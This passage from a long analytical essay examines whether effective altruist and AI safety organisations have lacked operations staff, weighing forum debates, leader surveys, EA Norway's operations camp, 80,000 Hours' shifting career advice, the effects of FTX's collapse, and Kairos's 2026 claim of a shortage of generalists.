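That person can be hard to find even if each skill is common. Suppose that 160 people apply, and that half could keep the accounts, half could run an event, half could recruit staff and half could handle legal compliance. If these abilities are unrelated, only 10 of the 160 could do all four. In practice the abilities are probably somewhat correlated, so the number would be higher, but generalists could still be scarce. An employer could sometimes solve the problem by outsourcing the accounting.

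### Designing systems or assisting a boss

Another forum writer objected that the movement had confused operations managers with personal assistants. In business, the writer explained, operations means producing and delivering what the organisation offers, and an operations manager tries to improve that process. In a sandwich shop with three employees and a long queue, for example, the manager works out who should cut the bread, add the fillings and take the money. A research institute could use the same approach to find out how many hours each publication takes and which distractions it could remove.

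On this view, someone who handles another person's email, calendar and travel is doing a different job. The writer had seen several advertisements for "operations managers" that listed such tasks. The writer suggested "administration" as a better name for work that supports an organisation's main activity, and guessed that 80,000 Hours had avoided the word because it sounds dull.

A commenter replied that the distinction makes little sense in an organisation with two to six staff, where much of the operations work inevitably looks like an assistant's. The writer accepted that the distinction is blurry at that size, but still worried about people who take a manager's job and end up doing menial tasks. One reader was excited about improving processes but disliked assistant work, and had "begrudgingly" ruled out a career in operations because the advertised jobs seemed to be mostly assistant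 work. This is only one person, but it shows how a vague job title can put off someone an employer may want.

### Ratings by role

In January 2022, someone who had spent two years in operations at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, rated the need for five kinds of operations staff from 0 to 10. A 0 meant there were too many, and a 10 meant the need was so dire that an employer would pay a $20,000 bonus to hire one.

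| Role | Need, 0 to 10 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant or chief of staff | 9 | Must think like the person they help and be content to stay behind the scenes |
| Manager | 8 | Must lead and motivate others, which matters more as organisations grow |
| Chief operating officer | 7 | Hard to find, but existing operations staff can grow into the role quickly |
| Project manager | 7 | In short supply, but not yet dire |
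| Junior project manager | 5 | Plenty of bright students are keen to help |

The rater said these numbers were an intuition informed by conversations with several other operations people. They are useful mainly for their order, which fits what Rowe and others had noticed among applicants, that beginners were easier to find than people who could take charge. The rater thought a graduate could become a project manager after two years of junior work, so employers might ease some of the shortage in more senior roles by training the beginners they already had.

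The job rated as the greatest need combines two quite different posts, personal assistant and chief of staff, and the writer on operations management wanted to keep it separate from operations. A personal assistant may spend the day on email and travel, while a chief of staff is a senior aide who can act for a leader. The rater saw them as two ends of a continuum and recommended higher pay for both, which suggests that employers could have done something to meet this need.

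The bonus that defines a 10 is also modest. The rater first set it at $50,000 and cut it after someone asked about the figure. Even $50,000 is far less than the millions of dollars at which leaders had valued their senior hires.

Rowe replied in the same discussion that people seemed to be describing a lack of executives. He said that if the movement was growing and its leaders had to share its values, it would naturally have more executive jobs than experienced people to fill them. But it seemed odd to him to call this an operations shortage, since most operations jobs are less senior and nobody outside the movement would describe founding an organisation as operations. He found good junior staff without much difficulty, especially when his organisation was willing to train them.

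The person who had started the discussion largely confirmed his reading. By a "severe" bottleneck they had mostly meant a lack of people who could run organisations concerned with the long-term future. They added that people with strong operations skills who could grow into such roles were also scarce, and that outstanding junior project managers were not easy to find. The two still disagreed about junior staff but agreed that the shortage of leaders was the worst.

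If organisations lack founders and directors, advising new graduates to apply for office manager jobs helps only if those jobs lead to bigger roles within a few years. Rowe also suggested that a founder who is weak at operations could hire someone early on who is good at it. Operations skill is therefore useful to a new organisation even if the founder lacks it.

### Did senior jobs put good candidates off?

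In an anonymous 2022 forum post, a manager blamed employers for much of the difficulty in filling senior operations roles. The manager had about nine years of experience as a generalist and had run teams of more than 20 people. Over a few months, many people had directly approached the manager about roles such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. The manager found many of the roles unappealing and did not apply.

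The author's main complaint was that employers wanted a senior person but described a junior job. An experienced manager expects to help set strategy, choose priorities, lead people and build the culture. But some job descriptions were more than half about putting processes in place. Others said the role would free the existing leaders to do strategic work, which the author took to mean doing whatever the leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that the new hire would be left out of the biggest strategic decisions for not being technical.

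The author also thought employers were too suspicious of outsiders. Some demanded experience at a known effective altruist organisation, or agreement with ideas that a reasonable person might question. One employer, the author had heard, treated a committed effective altruist as the "wildcard" in a final round because the candidate had never worked at such an organisation. The author argued that there were more senior posts than people in the movement with the right experience, and that outsiders would bring wider knowledge of how organisations succeed and fail. The author advised employers to work out what their leadership lacked before advertising, be honest about how much routine work the job involved, and study who dropped out of each hiring round and why.

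A commenter who helped to hire for senior operations posts disagreed with much of this. He had never seen an employer describe a job as badly as the author claimed, though he could easily believe it happened. He said that repetitive work is sometimes the most important work. He had spoken to about 60 people while choosing participants for a training programme, and he thought that hiring someone who refused to do that kind of work would cause serious problems. He also found that people who did not know the field often had strong opinions about strategy that made little sense in context. He said that if such a person joined, they would have to accept that leaders would often overrule them.

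The author replied that employers everywhere face many of the decisions the commenter considered special to his organisation, such as whether to hire junior or senior researchers and whether to encourage weekend work. The author thought experience of other workplaces would be especially useful in deciding about weekend work. The two agreed that their real disagreement was about whether the benefit of an outside view outweighs the drawback of missing context.

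The commenter is more persuasive on questions that depend on the research itself, and the author on how to run a workplace. An employer could give an experienced outsider real authority over staff and budgets and leave the research agenda to others. The post is one person's account and partly hearsay, including the report that the badly described jobs drew few great applicants. But its author has senior experience and looked at these jobs before deciding against them, a perspective missing from 80,000 Hours' 12 interviews.

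*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* recommends that employers look first for people with the managerial experience they need, then check their ethics and enthusiasm for the movement, and give them time to catch up once they start. The order of these checks affects where employers look, although it doesn't change who passes if they insist on both experience and mission alignment. A search that begins inside the movement will find few people with 15 years of management experience, and a newcomer can learn the movement's main ideas much faster than a committed member can gain that experience.

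### EA Norway's operations camp

EA Norway tried to help with hiring but came to doubt that hiring was the main problem. Its two leaders, Eirin Evjen and Jørgen Ljønes, began studying operations recruitment in autumn 2018, after 80,000 Hours called for more people to consider operations work. In February 2019 they announced plans for an operations camp in Oslo that summer. They had concluded that employers were short of candidates and also struggled to judge them. Talent, reliability and an understanding of effective altruism were hard to assess even in a work trial, and a bad senior hire was expensive.

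Evjen and Ljønes considered two versions of the camp. One would have given 10 to 15 beginners four to six weeks to try the work and learn some skills. The other would have given five to eight experienced people four to seven days to learn about effective altruist organisations. Both would have given employers better evidence of what each person could do. Evjen and Ljønes suspected that this evidence might be worth more than the training, and a commenter agreed that nobody would learn much in four days compared with what they had already learned. Another commenter warned that the long version might attract the wrong people, since very good organisers would probably be busy already. Evjen and Ljønes settled on a short camp for people with one or two years of experience.

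In March the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that help the movement as a whole, gave them $18,000. The first reason EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019) gives for the grant is that 80,000 Hours had identified unmet demand for operations experts as one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. The fund's managers also thought candidates had few good ways to test whether the work suited them.

The plan changed in April, after Evjen and Ljønes talked to people with more expertise. They realised that what they wanted was to increase the total amount of operations work that organisations could do, and that a camp might not be the best way to do it. They brought in Jah Ying Chung to lead a broader study. As Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019), in *An update on Operations Camp 2019*, explained, the team carried out nine interviews at eight organisations in Europe and sorted the problems people mentioned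 into 12 clusters:

- mentoring and coaching for operations staff
- developing professional skills
- networking among operations staff
- sharing good practice between organisations
- making time for strategic thinking
- hiring and developing junior staff
- internal communication and feedback
- keeping talented staff
- standardising and documenting policies
- reaching outside networks, for example to recruit
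- cultural problems in organisations and the movement
- accurate expectations of operations and of the organisation

At a workshop during a conference in San Francisco in June, 14 operations staff from eight organisations voted on which of these problems were most pressing for their own employer. Four more people, from three other organisations, answered through an online form. Five problems stood out however the team weighted the votes, and the top two were well ahead of the rest.

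The first was documentation. Operations staff moved from task to task without recording what they had learned, which wasted time, made legal compliance less certain and meant that knowledge was lost when people left. The second was keeping good staff, who were very expensive to replace. The third was finding time for strategy, the fourth was sharing good practice between organisations, and the fifth was culture, including a feeling that parts of the movement were cliquish and hard for newcomers to enter. The summary of the same update calls the fifth problem "onboarding and integrating new staff", which is related but not quite the same.

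Chung and colleagues dropped the camp. They wrote that other problems were more important and urgent, though they did not think recruitment was much less important or tractable than they had believed. Later accounts stated the finding more strongly. In November 2019, the EA Meta Fund's managers reported that none of the problems EA Norway had identified appeared to be recruitment, although two of the 12 clusters mentioned it. In their final report in January 2020, Evjen and Ljønes wrote that recruitment was not one of the main bottlenecks.

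The same report describes a one-hour session in London in October 2019, where 16 people from 12 organisations named their priorities for the next six to 12 months. Hiring new team members was one of the main answers, along with strategy, culture, staff development, documentation, moving offices and fundraising. Evjen and Ljønes warned that these answers were not directly comparable with those from San Francisco, where they had asked about the biggest problems rather than plans for the near future. Organisations that planned to hire did not necessarily expect to have trouble finding people.

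#### What 18 votes can show

The San Francisco vote used a better question than the leaders surveys did, because people had to say which problems were most pressing. But everyone who voted already had an operations job or something close to it, so an organisation that had searched for an operations manager for a year without finding one had nobody in that role to send to the workshop. Existing staff can explain what makes the work difficult, but asking them is a poor way to learn how many posts are empty.

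The list may also have split the vote. People worried about recruitment could choose between hiring junior staff and reaching outside networks, while those worried about documentation had one obvious choice. Each recruitment option could therefore finish behind a problem that fewer people cared about. "Hiring" could also mean either finding more operations staff or finding researchers, which operations staff often have to organise.

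The two leading problems also contribute to a shortage, because employers have to recruit again when staff leave. Suppose 20 organisations have 40 operations posts between them and people stay for two years on average. The organisations must then fill 20 posts a year. If people stayed for three years, they would have to fill about 13. That reduction of seven is roughly the number of posts the camp for experienced people could have filled if every participant had found a job, and it would recur every year. Working on retention may therefore have been a better way to ease the shortage than working on recruitment, as the turnover at FHI also suggests.

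Poor documentation could be either a cause or a result of having too few people. Someone who deals with one emergency after another has no time to write a manual, and hiring another person would help. But training a new colleague takes more of that person's time if there is no manual yet. Evjen and Ljønes found that operations staff felt overwhelmed and had no time for anything but immediate priorities, which fits both explanations. It would also explain why leaders in the same summer still said they needed more operations staff, while the staff themselves put better procedures first.

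The project is therefore better evidence that funders and organisers accepted hiring as the problem before anyone compared it with the alternatives than that operations staff were easy to find, for which it is weak evidence. In January 2019, 80,000 Hours and operations staff confirmed to EA Norway that recruitment was still a significant challenge. Evjen and Ljønes acknowledged that before applying for the grant they had not asked how pressing recruitment was compared with other operations problems, and they changed their plans once they did.

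### The April 2022 workshop

Operations staff from roughly eight to 12 organisations held a similar discussion in April 2022, when some employers were again complaining that they could not fill operations posts. The staff's main complaints were poor systems for keeping and sharing knowledge, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and a lack of respect.

Participants said they had no time to build better systems because they were always dealing with urgent problems. Colleagues expected them to be constantly on call and to take responsibility for every new idea. Several did tasks they were overqualified for, and one compared refilling the coffee to the labour of Sisyphus. Others said their employers left them out of staff retreats and strategic decisions. The summary of the discussion lists difficulty finding candidates among the less common complaints, and mentions restrictions on where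 people could work as one cause.

The organisers estimated the tallies without a systematic vote, and groups that support the movement were overrepresented. The meeting was also meant to find things to improve, so complaints were inevitable. Like EA Norway, the organisers heard only from people who already had jobs. Still, documentation and staff turnover came up again three years later with a partly different group, so these problems were probably not limited to 2019.

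The complaints about status and menial work also support the anonymous author's account of senior jobs. A capable person hired as an operations manager who spends the week on errands may leave, and the employer will have another vacancy to fill. One suggestion at the workshop was to lower hiring standards and choose people with fewer other options, since operations work doesn't require a doctorate.

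### Is a lack of managers an operations shortage?

Some leaders named problems other than hiring. The 2019 survey let respondents describe what held their organisation back apart from money and talent. Of the 17 comments that CEA published, 11 mentioned the capacity to manage, mentor, train or absorb staff. One leader wrote that new managers were already at risk of being overwhelmed. Another said that learning to do new kinds of work and training people for it was a much bigger bottleneck than finding good candidates. Two blamed university bureaucracy, and one organisation had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive.

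A larger pool of applicants will not help much if managers cannot take on more people. But managers' lack of capacity could still mean the organisation needs operations staff. By 80,000 Hours' definition, operations work includes recruiting people, preparing their contracts, showing them how things work and setting up a feedback system. The January 2022 ratings included managers as a type of operations staff. A commenter on EA Norway's early research suspected that talented people were plentiful and that organisations had too little operations capacity to hire them.

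The opposite answer is that many of the missing managers were research managers. In 2019, one leader could have hired more researchers if the organisation could have offered better supervision and guidance on what to study, and another had too few research mentors. Even an excellent office manager cannot give a new AI researcher that guidance. The leaders surveys also listed management and operations as separate skills. In the discussion of the April 2022 workshop, one commenter argued that management is an entirely different skill from research, and that organisations often gave operations teams the planning and people management that their managers were not good at.

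Whether hiring operations staff would ease a shortage of managers depends on how managers spend their time. Suppose a research manager has 30 hours a week for new staff and each newcomer takes 10, so the manager can take on three people. If four of those 10 hours go on paperwork, induction and logistics, an operations hire could take over that work. Each newcomer would then need six hours of the manager's time, and the manager could take on five people. In that case, the lack of managers is partly a lack of operations staff. If only one hour in 10 goes on such work, the manager could still take on only three people after the operations hire, and the organisation needs another research manager.

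The 2019 comments suggest both situations existed. Leaders who complained about onboarding in general might have gained a lot from a good operations manager, while those who lacked research supervisors would have gained much less. The survey cannot show which situation was more common, because CEA asked how constrained each organisation was but not how its managers spent their time.

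## Did the shortage end by 2020, and did it return?

In 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of Todd and Duda's 2018 article, warning that it was "somewhat out of date". The charity wrote that the article and other efforts had made people in the movement more interested in operations. Operations jobs also seemed easier to fill than before with people who weren't already active in the movement. As a result, several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, leaving fewer openings and more competition for each one.

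80,000 Hours thought the need for more operations staff was "somewhat less" than in 2018 but would persist as the movement grew, and it still called operations a promising career. It gave no figures for applicants, hires or vacancies. The remark about outsiders matters most, because Todd and Duda had written that hiring operations staff from the private sector usually did not work out. If employers could now hire outsiders successfully, part of the shortage had come from looking only inside the movement.

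Todd also told his colleague Arden Koehler that the movement was by then less short of generally able, interested people. It might instead have an "organizational bottleneck", meaning that it struggled to work out who could contribute, to train and manage them, and to find things for them to do. 80,000 Hours' definition of operations includes some of this work, so operations jobs could have become easier to fill while organisations still had too little capacity to take people on.

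### Why operations left the priority paths

80,000 Hours also removed operations from its priority paths, the careers it most recommended. When a forum user asked about this in January 2022, someone at the charity replied that the bottleneck had eased a bit by early 2020. Another reason was that operations was already part of a broader priority path, working at effective altruist organisations. The charity thought research jobs at these organisations were a big bottleneck too, and did not want to list those separately either.

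The overlap was not new, though. 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths* presents an earlier version of the list, and its ten paths include both operations and work at effective altruist organisations. The charity had once thought operations deserved its own entry despite the overlap, so it probably changed its mind because the need had fallen. The overlap may explain why a fairly small drop in need was enough.

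The forum user objected that five of the nine priority paths now had "research" in their titles and none mentioned operations, so readers would probably conclude that operations skills mattered much less than they did. In the same discussion, someone with a background in operations who wanted to switch to working in the movement in mid-career said they had been "somewhat disappointed" to read the 2020 note. Employers had said they lacked experienced candidates like this. If the 2018 article drew people into operations, the 2020 note could have put some of them off, and neither effect would depend on how many jobs there were.

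### Four explanations for the easing

80,000 Hours gave much of the credit to its own advice, but at least three other explanations would also account for the successful hiring rounds and fewer openings.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice worked | More strong applicants from inside the movement after March 2018, with insiders filling most posts | Employers' application records; public career histories of the people hired |
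| Employers caught up with their backlog | Fewer advertisements, even if the same people apply | Archived job listings |
| Employers relaxed their standards | More hires from outside; fewer advertisements that demand knowledge of effective altruism | Career histories; the wording of old advertisements |
| Advisers had overstated the shortage | Several good candidates for most posts even before the article | Application records from 2017 and early 2018 |

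Checking the old job advertisements and career histories would take patience, but most are public. The application records belong to employers, who may not have kept them. Until someone checks these sources, the best evidence is what people working in operations noticed at the time.

Eli_Nathan, who disagreed with 80,000 Hours about the effective altruism movement's members, gave three reasons in January 2021 why people had stopped talking about operations careers. Organisations had managed to hire from outside the movement, including people fairly new to its ideas. Members were generally not interested in the jobs or not qualified for them. And a movement of more than 10,000 people had little reason to discuss a career with only a few openings a year.

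80,000 Hours and Eli_Nathan could both be right if more members applied but employers still hired outsiders. In that case, the advice would have increased the number of applicants but done little to fill the posts. Rowe remembered more strong candidates in 2022 than in 2018, which is some evidence that the advice helped, but he was comparing two different employers. The advice may well have helped, but 80,000 Hours' claim that it was a main cause is the least well-supported claim in the note.

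Eli_Nathan thought that employers had hired people from outside the movement partly out of necessity, because some jobs needed experience that few members had, such as several years of running the finances of small nonprofits. He concluded that readers should be more sceptical that operations staff need to share the movement's values. Like Todd and Duda, he expected shared values to matter less as organisations grew.

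He still thought it useful to hire people who shared the movement's values, but wrote that qualified ones were often in short supply, because members who could do operations well usually had other things they were better at or enjoyed more. Talented graduates from outside the movement would often rather work for Google or McKinsey than do unglamorous work at a nonprofit for less money. So hiring from outside may have worked well for experienced finance managers but poorly for gifted graduate assistants.

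Rowe also suspected that standards had changed. He thought, without being sure, that 80,000 Hours had probably prioritised operations either because some non-remote employers had trouble hiring or because employers had demanded very close agreement with the movement's values. In the second case, employers might since have become less strict. If so, "relaxed" may be the wrong word, since an employer loses nothing by dropping an unnecessary requirement.

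The backlog explanation works even if applicants and standards stay the same, because the number of openings depends on how fast organisations grow as well as on their size. Suppose, with invented figures, that effective altruist organisations employ 100 operations staff and a fifth of the staff leave each year. If the organisations grow by half in a year, they have 70 openings: 50 new posts and 20 replacements. If growth then slows to 10%, the 150 staff they now employ generate only 45 openings the next year: 15 new posts and 30 replacements. With 300 people applying each year, the number of applicants per opening rises from about four to almost seven. Operations has become a more competitive career, even though the organisations are still growing and none has lost funding.

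This explanation fits what 80,000 Hours wrote about fewer openings, and it implies that the shortage will return when growth speeds up again. The explanation that advisers had overstated the shortage also has some support. Rowe was surprised when 80,000 Hours made operations a priority, and so were several others he spoke to in operations. But their reaction is not evidence about FHI, where Singh described posts that stayed open for a very long time.

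Outside hiring is the best-supported explanation because both accounts mention it, and the end of a backlog probably also contributed. Only some employers seem to have had a shortage, so a general claim about the movement would have been too strong even in 2018.

### The complaints of January 2022

The anonymous forum user who asked about the priority paths worked in policy and had talked to senior people at three or more organisations. They thought the operations bottleneck might be worse than ever, and that it was holding up existing projects and preventing new ones from starting.

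Anya Hunt, who worked on recruitment at Open Philanthropy, largely agreed. She could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that had recently told her they were struggling to find skilled operations staff who shared their aims. Over the previous year, people in the movement had asked her to recommend candidates for operations more often than for any other role. She attributed the change to established organisations trying to expand and new projects trying to start.

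Hunt's evidence is better than a list of skills that leaders would like more of, because she compared operations with other roles and heard from employers who had tried to hire. It is still limited, because asking a recruiter for names takes little effort, and employers may ask more often about operations because they already know where to find researchers. Hunt was also recruiting for operations herself, and said in the same comment that Open Philanthropy was hiring for virtually every operations function.

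80,000 Hours replied that the bottleneck had perhaps worsened again and that it would consider changing the 2020 note, ideally after another survey of leaders. The forum user suggested instead that the need had been there all along and early 2020 was the exception. The 2019 leaders survey somewhat supports this, because about half the respondents still wanted operations staff for their own organisations only months before the supposed easing.

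Another participant wondered whether the employers with problems were paying less than the market rate, or whether famous organisations were getting many applications while new ones got few. The difference in fame could help to reconcile Hunt's account with Rowe's, because a little-known employer may have to ask a recruiter for names, while Rethink Priorities can pick from 100 applications. In *EA no longer expanding empire*, Sempere (2023) recalled that new organisations had "pop[ped] up like mushrooms" at the time, when money was easy to get.

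### Back on the list

80,000 Hours restored operations to its list of highest-impact career paths in March 2022, when *EA Organization Updates March 2022* (2022) announced a new version of the list. In the thread *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, 80,000 Hours explained that operations had become less of a bottleneck a few years earlier but was "back" because of a new focus on rapidly scaling new organisations.

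80,000 Hours said it listed the most pressing global problems, identified what was holding up progress on each, looked for careers that would help and that at least 30 people could pursue, and ranked those careers by impact. It called the ranking "sketchy" and thought a person's fit usually mattered more. With so much more funding available, it thought the key bottleneck was now a lack of people to found projects, so it added a profile on founding organisations and moved earning to give down the list. It brought operations back as something those organisations would need.

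It did not cite a new survey, although in January it had wanted one before changing its advice. It seems to have relied on conversations and on the argument that more money means more organisations, which need more operations staff. This is sensible, but it assumes that the supply of staff would not keep up, and Rowe had been telling the same forum that he had plenty of candidates.

80,000 Hours had also changed its categories. It later grouped its top-recommended careers under ten headings, including operations and building the effective altruism community. The list no longer included, under that name, the broader path of working at effective altruist organisations, which had once made a separate entry for operations seem redundant. The removal and return of operations are therefore a poor measure of how much the need for staff changed, because both partly reflect how the charity arranged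 its list.

In a job advertisement that closed in April 2022, 80,000 Hours said it expected its staff to grow by about 50% that year and wanted an operations specialist to help manage the growth. It offered about £58,400 to someone with one year of relevant experience. That was roughly $77,000 at the exchange rate of the time, near the top of the range that one of its staff had given in 2019 for entry-level pay at the most competitive organisations. Arrow's model of a shortage would predict that pay rises with demand, but this is a single advertisement, and prices in general had risen too.

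### After FTX

In 2022 part of the movement's new money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, through the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. Sempere compared the movement before the collapse to an expanding empire, which can reward its members with newly conquered land. He expected much less of this kind of reward in 2023, because FTX was gone and a fall in the stock market had reduced the money available to Open Philanthropy, which was once again the main funder.

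FTX's collapse should have eased any shortage, because fewer new organisations would need staff and people who had lost their grants would need jobs. Within weeks, someone had set up *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* to put them in touch with employers. Rethink Priorities postponed some research posts it had planned to open the following month, though it still expected to open them later in 2023. Hiring fewer researchers also means less operations work, such as handling contracts, payroll and desks.

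Yet operations hiring did not stop. On 14 December 2022, a month after FTX's bankruptcy, a forum post announced that Open Philanthropy was hiring for "lots of" operations roles. Open Philanthropy is a poor test of what happened to groups that had relied on the Future Fund, because its money did not come from FTX and it had said in January that it would be hiring for operations for the foreseeable future. Its hiring could also reflect a lag, since an organisation that has doubled its grantmaking staff may need another year to build the systems and support those staff need, even if it stops growing.

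Not all funding fell, although fewer people donated through EA Funds, a platform for giving to effective altruist projects. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* reports that the number of donors had grown year on year in every month from 2017 until December 2022, when the growth stopped. By early 2023 the number was about 10% lower than a year before, and by September about 20% lower. These figures count donors rather than dollars, and most organisations' payrolls depend far more on a few large funders. The largest, Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mainly distributed, was still expanding. It later announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, but generally planned to give more to the rest.

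80,000 Hours did not move operations back down its list of top-recommended careers, and an archive of the list that runs to September 2025 still includes it. In the current version of its operations article, 80,000 Hours has dropped the 2020 note and still cites the funding growth of 2021 and 2022 as a reason organisations need more operations staff. It does not mention that the need had once eased, or that one of the main sources of the new funding has since collapsed.

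80,000 Hours' own need for operations work grew over the longer run. According to *Operations generalists*, its August 2025 job notice, its operations team had ten full-time staff. The whole charity had fewer staff than that in 2017. Some of this growth may have replaced services that it used to share with CEA, but with teams this large, operations can remain a sizeable career even when the skill is no longer scarce, because staff who leave have to be replaced whether or not the organisation is growing.

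### The 2024 survey

The movement's leaders answered more surveys in the five years after the 2019 leaders survey, but not all of these covered skills. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* lists a survey of 41 invitees on topics such as how to divide resources between causes and what to learn from the past year, and a separate survey of 19 AI safety experts that covered talent needs. The closest match to the earlier question about skills came in 2024, when Rethink Priorities, CEA and 80,000 Hours surveyed 25 people at that year's forum, a meeting for people who run or fund organisations that support the movement.

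*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reported how these people rated, from 1 to 7, the value of recruiting for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training the lowest, 3.0. Moss and Sleegers singled out leadership, management, government and policy expertise, and media skills as the most highly valued, but not operations. They named operations as one of three skills on which respondents agreed more than usual, though this does not show that respondents rated it highly. A forum commenter later listed examples of the most and least valued skills in the survey, and operations was in neither list.

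Operations had gone from first place in 2018 to sixth in 2019 and was outside the leading group in 2024, but the questions differed too much for these results to show a long decline. In 2024 respondents rated every skill instead of choosing up to six, and they did so only for the movement as a whole, not for their own organisations. The organisers had also chosen guests with a particular focus on funding decisions and the movement's public image, which may have raised the ratings for media skills. If leaders now counted a chief operating officer under "leadership" or "management", the rating for "operations" would not reflect a need for senior operations staff.

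The dollar values are also hard to compare. On average, respondents valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 and a senior one at $1.45 million. The averages in earlier surveys were above $1 million and $7 million, but Moss and Sleegers pointed out that those questions were about losing an existing employee for three years, not leaving a post empty. The lower averages therefore do not show that staff had become easier to find.

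Two other answers bear more directly on a shortage, though they concern all jobs. The median value of hiring a second-choice junior candidate rather than nobody was $95,000. Moss and Sleegers thought this might only just cover the cost of the hire, so an employer could reasonably turn down a capable runner-up and leave the post open. Rethink Priorities also asked how much extra money organisations could use in the next year while still doing at least half as much good per dollar as before, and the median answer was $5 million. Organisations that could usefully spend that much more cannot have thought that a lack of staff made extra money nearly useless. They may have had advertising or grants in mind, but in 2024 many of them seem to have felt short of money again.

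### Does the need follow the money?

The history so far suggests a cycle. When money arrives, organisations expand, and some months later they find that they need more people to run them. When money becomes scarce, they stop expanding and the shortage fades. The shortage seems to follow new money within a year, if Hunt was right that the need had grown mostly during 2021. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was again reporting that organisations working on AI struggled to fill senior management and operations roles, as donors prepared to give much more.

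But the cycle has only about five turns, and funding and the need for operations staff did not clearly move together in all of them. Funding and the reported need both rose before 2018, in 2021 and 2022, and again by 2026. The need eased between 2018 and 2020, but 80,000 Hours did not mention any fall in funding when it explained why. Slower growth could account for the easing, as in the example of the 100 operations staff, but nobody has shown that growth slowed at the right time. After FTX, funding fell at many organisations, but it is unclear whether the need fell too. Even if it did, that would make four matches out of five, and if each match were a coin toss, there would be at least four about 19% of the time (6 in 32).

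The observations are also less independent than the coin tosses. In 2022, 80,000 Hours inferred a greater need partly from the growth in funding, so its advice would have followed funding whether or not employers were struggling to hire. Hunt's account avoids this problem because she reported what employers had told her. But there is no equivalent account from a recruiter in 2020 or 2023, when the need was supposedly low.

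Rowe's experience is the best evidence that money and growth alone do not cause a shortage of operations staff. In his four years as chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, he helped it grow from around ten staff to more than 100, counting projects that it hosted. It grew faster than most of the employers that complained of a shortage in 2018. Yet in a later forum discussion he still thought operations staff were easy to hire compared with other staff, though senior ones were probably harder. A former colleague who hired mostly researchers believed that operations and management often did more good than research, and Rowe wondered whether each of them was seeing only their own side of the market. If a remote employer can grow tenfold without running short, a shortage must also depend on where the employer is, whom it will consider and how senior the job is.

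80,000 Hours is well placed to settle the question because its job board lists thousands of jobs a year. It could measure how long operations listings stayed open and how often employers readvertised the same job, then compare the figures with those for research jobs in each quarter since 2018. If operations jobs took longer to fill than research jobs in 2022 but not in 2020 or 2023, the case that the shortage came and went would be much stronger. If both took about as long to fill throughout, then the changes were mainly in the amount of hiring and the attention people paid to it.

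## Do AI safety organisations lack operations staff now?

By 2026, people who thought AI safety organisations were short of staff talked less about "operations" and more about "generalists", meaning people who run projects, programmes or organisations rather than do research. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people to enter the field, made the case for a generalist shortage most directly in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026). It argued that the field had got much better at producing researchers, and that generalists were now "the binding constraint".

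Kairos relied on two years of running training programmes, its own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior people over the previous six months. Those people said that the hardest jobs to fill included programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders, communications staff and senior operations people with expertise in an area such as cybersecurity. Kairos wrote that research vacancies at many organisations attract dozens of qualified applicants. It added that other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

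This evidence is more useful than the 2018 count of skills because it compares two kinds of job and counts suitable people instead of applicants. But it is weakened by a detail in a footnote: the non-research vacancies were mainly ones that required more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. If Kairos picked jobs with a demanding requirement, it is not surprising that few applicants met it. The vacancies counted probably excluded jobs such as an accountant at an institute.

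Kairos also expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven non-research fellowships to train about 300. That is seven or eight research places for every non-research place. But it estimated that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work in the field, a ratio of around ten to one. Training places are split in much the same way as jobs, so the imbalance alone does not show a shortage of generalists.

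The seven on the list train journalists, founders, communicators, policy staff for the United States and the European Union, and organisers of university groups, but none trains people for operations. This may matter less than a lack of research training would, because people can learn to run a payroll or manage a programme in an ordinary job, while few ordinary jobs teach AI safety research.

Kairos used the term "binding constraint" to say that generalists are harder to find than researchers and that their scarcity does more to stop money and ideas from turning into results. It declined to say that generalists do more good than researchers, which the term implies, but it came close elsewhere when it wrote that extra researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%.

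Kairos also had an interest in the claim that there was a shortage. The same post announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that Kairos was launching with Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. Kairos may well have started the residency because it believed the claim, but it also needed to convince funders and applicants that the shortage was real.

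The first cohort shows what Kairos meant by a generalist. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes two residents who worked as chiefs of staff, one who organised events and one who worked on recruiting. Many of the others built programmes to bring more people into the field. None of the projects was in finance, law or payroll. Even if Kairos is right, the shortage it described is somewhat different from the one 80,000 Hours announced in 2018.

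### Hard and soft operations

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Kairos also answered the objection that some of the hundreds of applicants must be good enough, by dividing operations into two kinds. "Hard" operations covers finance, law and personnel, where experienced professionals usually do well without knowing anything about AI safety. "Soft" operations covers programme management, talent management and general roles, where Kairos argued that a detailed understanding of the field matters more than professional expertise, because an outsider would miss valuable opportunities.

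In the 2018 article, almost all operations staff were expected to fit in with effective altruism. Kairos conceded a good deal by dropping that requirement for much of the work normally called "operations". The distinction also improves on the earlier arguments about what "operations" covers, because an accountant and a would-be programme manager can draw different conclusions from it.

80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its 2026 career review. It says that chief operating officers nearly always hand payroll and taxes to other staff or to consultants, and that employers usually require less knowledge of AI safety for narrowly defined jobs, such as building IT systems, but can require a great deal for senior ones. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders,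 for instance by drawing up a budget on the assumption that very powerful AI may arrive soon.

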